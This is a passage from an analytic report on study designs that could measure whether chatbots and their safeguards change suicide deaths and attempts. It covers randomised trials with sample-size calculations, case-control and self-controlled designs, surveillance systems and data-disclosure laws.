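A trial that compares the current chatbot with a safer one makes the same comparison a court makes in a design case. It cannot show what would happen without chatbots, but it does account for source substitution. If a new safeguard makes the safer chatbot refuse a question and the person finds the answer on a forum and dies, the trial counts that death in the safer chatbot's group.

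The main obstacle is size. Let λ₁ be the yearly rate of suicide in one group and λ₂ the rate in the other. The number of person-years needed in each group is

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) ÷ (λ₁ − λ₂)².

A person-year is one person followed for one year. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For deaths at 14 per 100,000 and a 20% higher rate in the other group, λ₁ is 0.00014 and λ₂ is 0.000168. Their sum is 0.000308 and their difference 0.000028, so

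T = 7.84 × 0.000308 ÷ 0.000028² ≈ 3.1 million.

A safeguard should lower the rate, and detecting a 20% reduction takes slightly fewer people than detecting a 20% increase because the difference is larger relative to chance variation. Attempts are far more common than deaths. Singichetti and colleagues cite an estimate that 2.9 million Americans aged 12 and over attempted suicide in 2024, about 1% of that population. The last two rows of the table use assumed rates for people who have told a chatbot that they intend to kill themselves.

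| Group and outcome | Yearly rate | Person-years per group, 20% rise | Person-years per group, 20% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population, deaths | 14 per 100,000 | 3.1 million | 2.5 million |
| General population, attempts | 1% | 43,000 | 35,000 |
| People who disclosed intent, deaths | 0.1% | 430,000 | 350,000 |
| People who disclosed intent, attempts | 10% | 4,300 | 3,500 |

These figures apply only if the safeguard affects everyone in the trial. If only one participant in ten ever mentions suicide, a 20% reduction among those people becomes 2% overall, and a trial measuring deaths would need about 277 million person-years in each group. Assigning people to groups when they disclose a suicidal thought would be much more efficient.

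A university could run a trial that measures suicide attempts, at least among people at high risk. A trial that measures deaths would be too big for a university, but a large company could run one. OpenAI estimates that over a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in ChatGPT, which is more than the two groups in the third row would need. OpenAI would also have to follow them for long enough to tell whether the safeguard prevented deaths or only delayed them. Following 4.2 million people for a month gives the same 350,000 person-years as following 350,000 people for a year, but it would miss deaths that were delayed until the next month.

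Companies also don't normally know which of their users have died. They would need permission to match accounts to death and hospital records.

### Comparing people who died with people who lived

Researchers can avoid following millions of people by using a case-control study, which starts with people who have died. They compare these people (the cases) with similar people who are alive (the controls) and count how many in each group had the exposure. The invented example below has 200 people who died by suicide and 400 living people of the same ages with a similar history of suicidal thoughts. Both groups are divided by where they sought information or support about suicide in the previous month.

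| Source used | Died | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 60 | 80 |
| Search engine or forum | 40 | 60 |
| Neither | 100 | 260 |

The usual measure is the odds ratio. Compared with people who used neither source, chatbot users have an odds ratio of (60 ÷ 100) ÷ (80 ÷ 260), or 1.95. Because suicide is rare, this means their risk was roughly twice as high. For people who used a search engine or forum, the ratio is 1.73. Comparing chatbot users directly with them gives (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (80 ÷ 60), or 1.13, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.90. In this example, most of the apparent added risk among chatbot users is shared by anyone who looked for something about suicide online. Either those people were already in more danger or the sources are about equally harmful. A study that measured only chatbot use would not have shown this.

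The choice of controls matters just as much. If the 400 living people came from the general population, perhaps only eight would have discussed suicide with a chatbot. The odds ratio comparing chatbot users with everyone else would then be 21, mainly because the controls were not suicidal.

Researchers also need the same kind of evidence for both groups. Police can search the phone of someone who has died, while a living person usually just answers a questionnaire. Suppose 30% of each group had talked to a chatbot about suicide, but half of the living people who had done so didn't report it. Researchers would then record 30% against 15% and calculate an odds ratio of 2.4, when the true ratio is 1. The best controls would be people who agree to share their chat logs, although they may differ from those who refuse.

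In the US, the National Violent Death Reporting System could supply the cases. It collects summaries of death investigations, which draw on interviews with relatives and searches of devices. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (Ananthasubramaniam, Thulin and colleagues, 2025) covers 29,124 suicides at ages 10 to 24 from 2013 to 2022. About a third of the summaries contained a word or phrase linked to online activity, such as "text" or "social media". The researchers say that an activity mentioned in a summary was probably relevant to the death, but that many relevant activities are never mentioned. They also say the registry can't be used by itself to estimate risk, because it covers only people who died.

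Their data end in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can provide a baseline but no evidence about chatbots. In 2020 the registry did not cover California or New York, where the first companion chatbot laws later took effect. Later records would be far more useful if investigators asked a standard question about chatbots in every death investigation, particularly if they also recorded searches and forum use.

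Matching people on distress does not fully solve reverse causation, because researchers need to know how distressed those people were before they started using the chatbot. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people, just over half of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. It related what chatbots had said to them to how they fared, adjusting for current distress and active suicidal thoughts. Everyone answered only once. If a chatbot's replies had made some of them suicidal, adjusting for suicidal thoughts would remove part of the harm the researchers were looking for. But leaving out the adjustment would exaggerate the harm if suicidal people had provoked those replies.

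### Comparing the same person on different days

A self-controlled design compares each person with themselves at different times, so anything that stays the same, such as sex, upbringing or a long-standing illness, cancels out. Chat logs suit this design because they record the time of every message.

Suppose 100 people needed hospital treatment after a suicide attempt. Researchers check whether each person talked to a chatbot about suicide in the 24 hours before the attempt, and whether they did so on the same day a week earlier.

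| When they talked to a chatbot about suicide | People |
|---|---|
| Only before the attempt | 40 |
| Only a week earlier | 10 |
| Both | 10 |
| Neither | 40 |

The estimate leaves out people who did the same on both days, because they provide no information about how the days differ. For the other 50, it is 40 ÷ 10, or 4, which seems to show that such a conversation quadruples the short-term risk of an attempt.

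Rising distress could produce these same numbers even if the chatbot had no effect. Suppose each person would talk to a chatbot about suicide on 20% of ordinary days and 50% of days in crisis, and all the attempts happened during crises. The chance of a conversation only before the attempt is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The chance of one only on the ordinary day is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Among 100 people, that gives 40 and 10, a ratio of 4. The design controls for differences between people, but not for distress that changes from day to day and raises the chance of both a conversation and an attempt.

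A fairer comparison would use an earlier crisis that the same person got through. If conversations were equally likely in both crises, 25 people would have had a conversation only before the attempt and 25 only in the earlier crisis, and the ratio would be 1. To find the earlier crises, researchers would need a measure of distress that doesn't come from the chatbot, such as the repeated phone ratings that Coppersmith and colleagues collected. Some bias would remain if the crisis that ended in an attempt was worse than the earlier one. Search histories would also help, because if searches about suicide rose fourfold before the attempt too, there would be little reason to single out the chatbot.

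Even with better data, the design would have another limit, because it shows only whether a conversation affected when an attempt happened. A harmful reply that brought an attempt forward by a week would raise the ratio as much as one that caused an attempt that would otherwise never have happened.

Comparing chatbot replies that differ by chance would avoid the problem of rising distress. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two equally distressed people can send the same message and get different answers, one urging them to call a friend and the other agreeing that nothing will help. A company could compare what happened over the following year to people who got each kind of reply. This would be close to a randomised trial, without assigning anyone to a worse reply. The comparison would have to start from the first reply that differed, because later messages depend on what the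 chatbot has already written. Like a trial of safeguards, it could show the harm of bad replies compared with good ones, but not the harm of chatbots compared with search engines.

### Who holds the data

Official death counts are now published quickly but contain no information about chatbots. *Near to real-time suspected suicide surveillance (nRTSSS) for England* (2026) uses police reports and published its April 2026 figures at the end of July. It recorded 40 suspected suicides at ages 10 to 24 in April, from police forces covering 70% of the population. The average over the previous two years was about 33 a month, and chance can move the monthly count by a third in either direction. The system could detect a sudden, large rise among young people but not a gradual one of 5%.

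Databases of AI incidents cannot be used to tell added harm from displaced harm. After removing duplicates and composite stories, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found one case of suicide linked to conversational AI in 2024, and three cases of suicide, self-harm or murder-suicide in 2025. These cases all reached the news, so the increase could just reflect more attention from reporters.

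Chatbot companies hold most of the missing data, and new laws will make them disclose only a little of it. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that California will require annual reports from July 2027, while New York requires none. Hawaii's law calls for "evidence-based methods" of measuring suicidal thoughts, according to Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Saltz and Leibowicz report that legal and competitive concerns limit what companies share, even with each other. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, which summarizes a workshop with company staff, lists "evaluating outcomes that actually matter" among the unsolved problems.

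The table sets each design against the four tests, assuming that researchers could get the data.

| Design | Counts all methods | Shows time displacement | Deals with reverse causation | Compares with other sources | Data needed and who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National trends | Yes | Yes, over years | No | No | Deaths by age (statistics agencies); chatbot use (survey researchers) |
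| Interrupted time series of a safeguard | Yes | Yes, over years | Mostly | Only with the earlier version | Monthly deaths (statistics agencies); launch dates (companies) |
| Age limit at 18 | Yes | No, because users soon turn 18 | Mostly | Yes, for those who lose access | Deaths by exact age (statistics agencies); true ages of users (Character.AI) |
| State laws with different dates | Yes | Yes, if the laws stay different | Mostly | Only with less regulated chatbots | Deaths by state (CDC); changes made in each state (companies) |
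| Outages | Yes | Only if counting continues afterwards | Yes | Yes, in the short term | Attempts by hour (hospitals); outage records (companies) |
| Italy's 2023 block | Yes | Poorly, as it lasted under a month | Yes | Yes | Daily deaths (Italian authorities); use by country (OpenAI) |
| Withdrawal of a model | Yes | Yes, over years | Mostly | Only with the new model | Users' access to each model (OpenAI); linked health records (health agencies) |
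| Randomised test of a safeguard | Yes | Yes, with long follow-up | Yes | Only with the current chatbot | Accounts (companies) linked to deaths and hospital visits (health agencies) |
| Case-control study | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, if it records them | Death investigations and devices (coroners, police, families); logs of living volunteers |
| Self-controlled study | Yes | No | Only for traits that don't change | Yes, with search histories | Timed logs (companies, users); dates of attempts (hospitals); distress ratings (researchers) |
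| Chance differences between replies | Yes | Yes, with long follow-up | Yes | No | Full logs (companies) linked to deaths and hospital visits (health agencies) |
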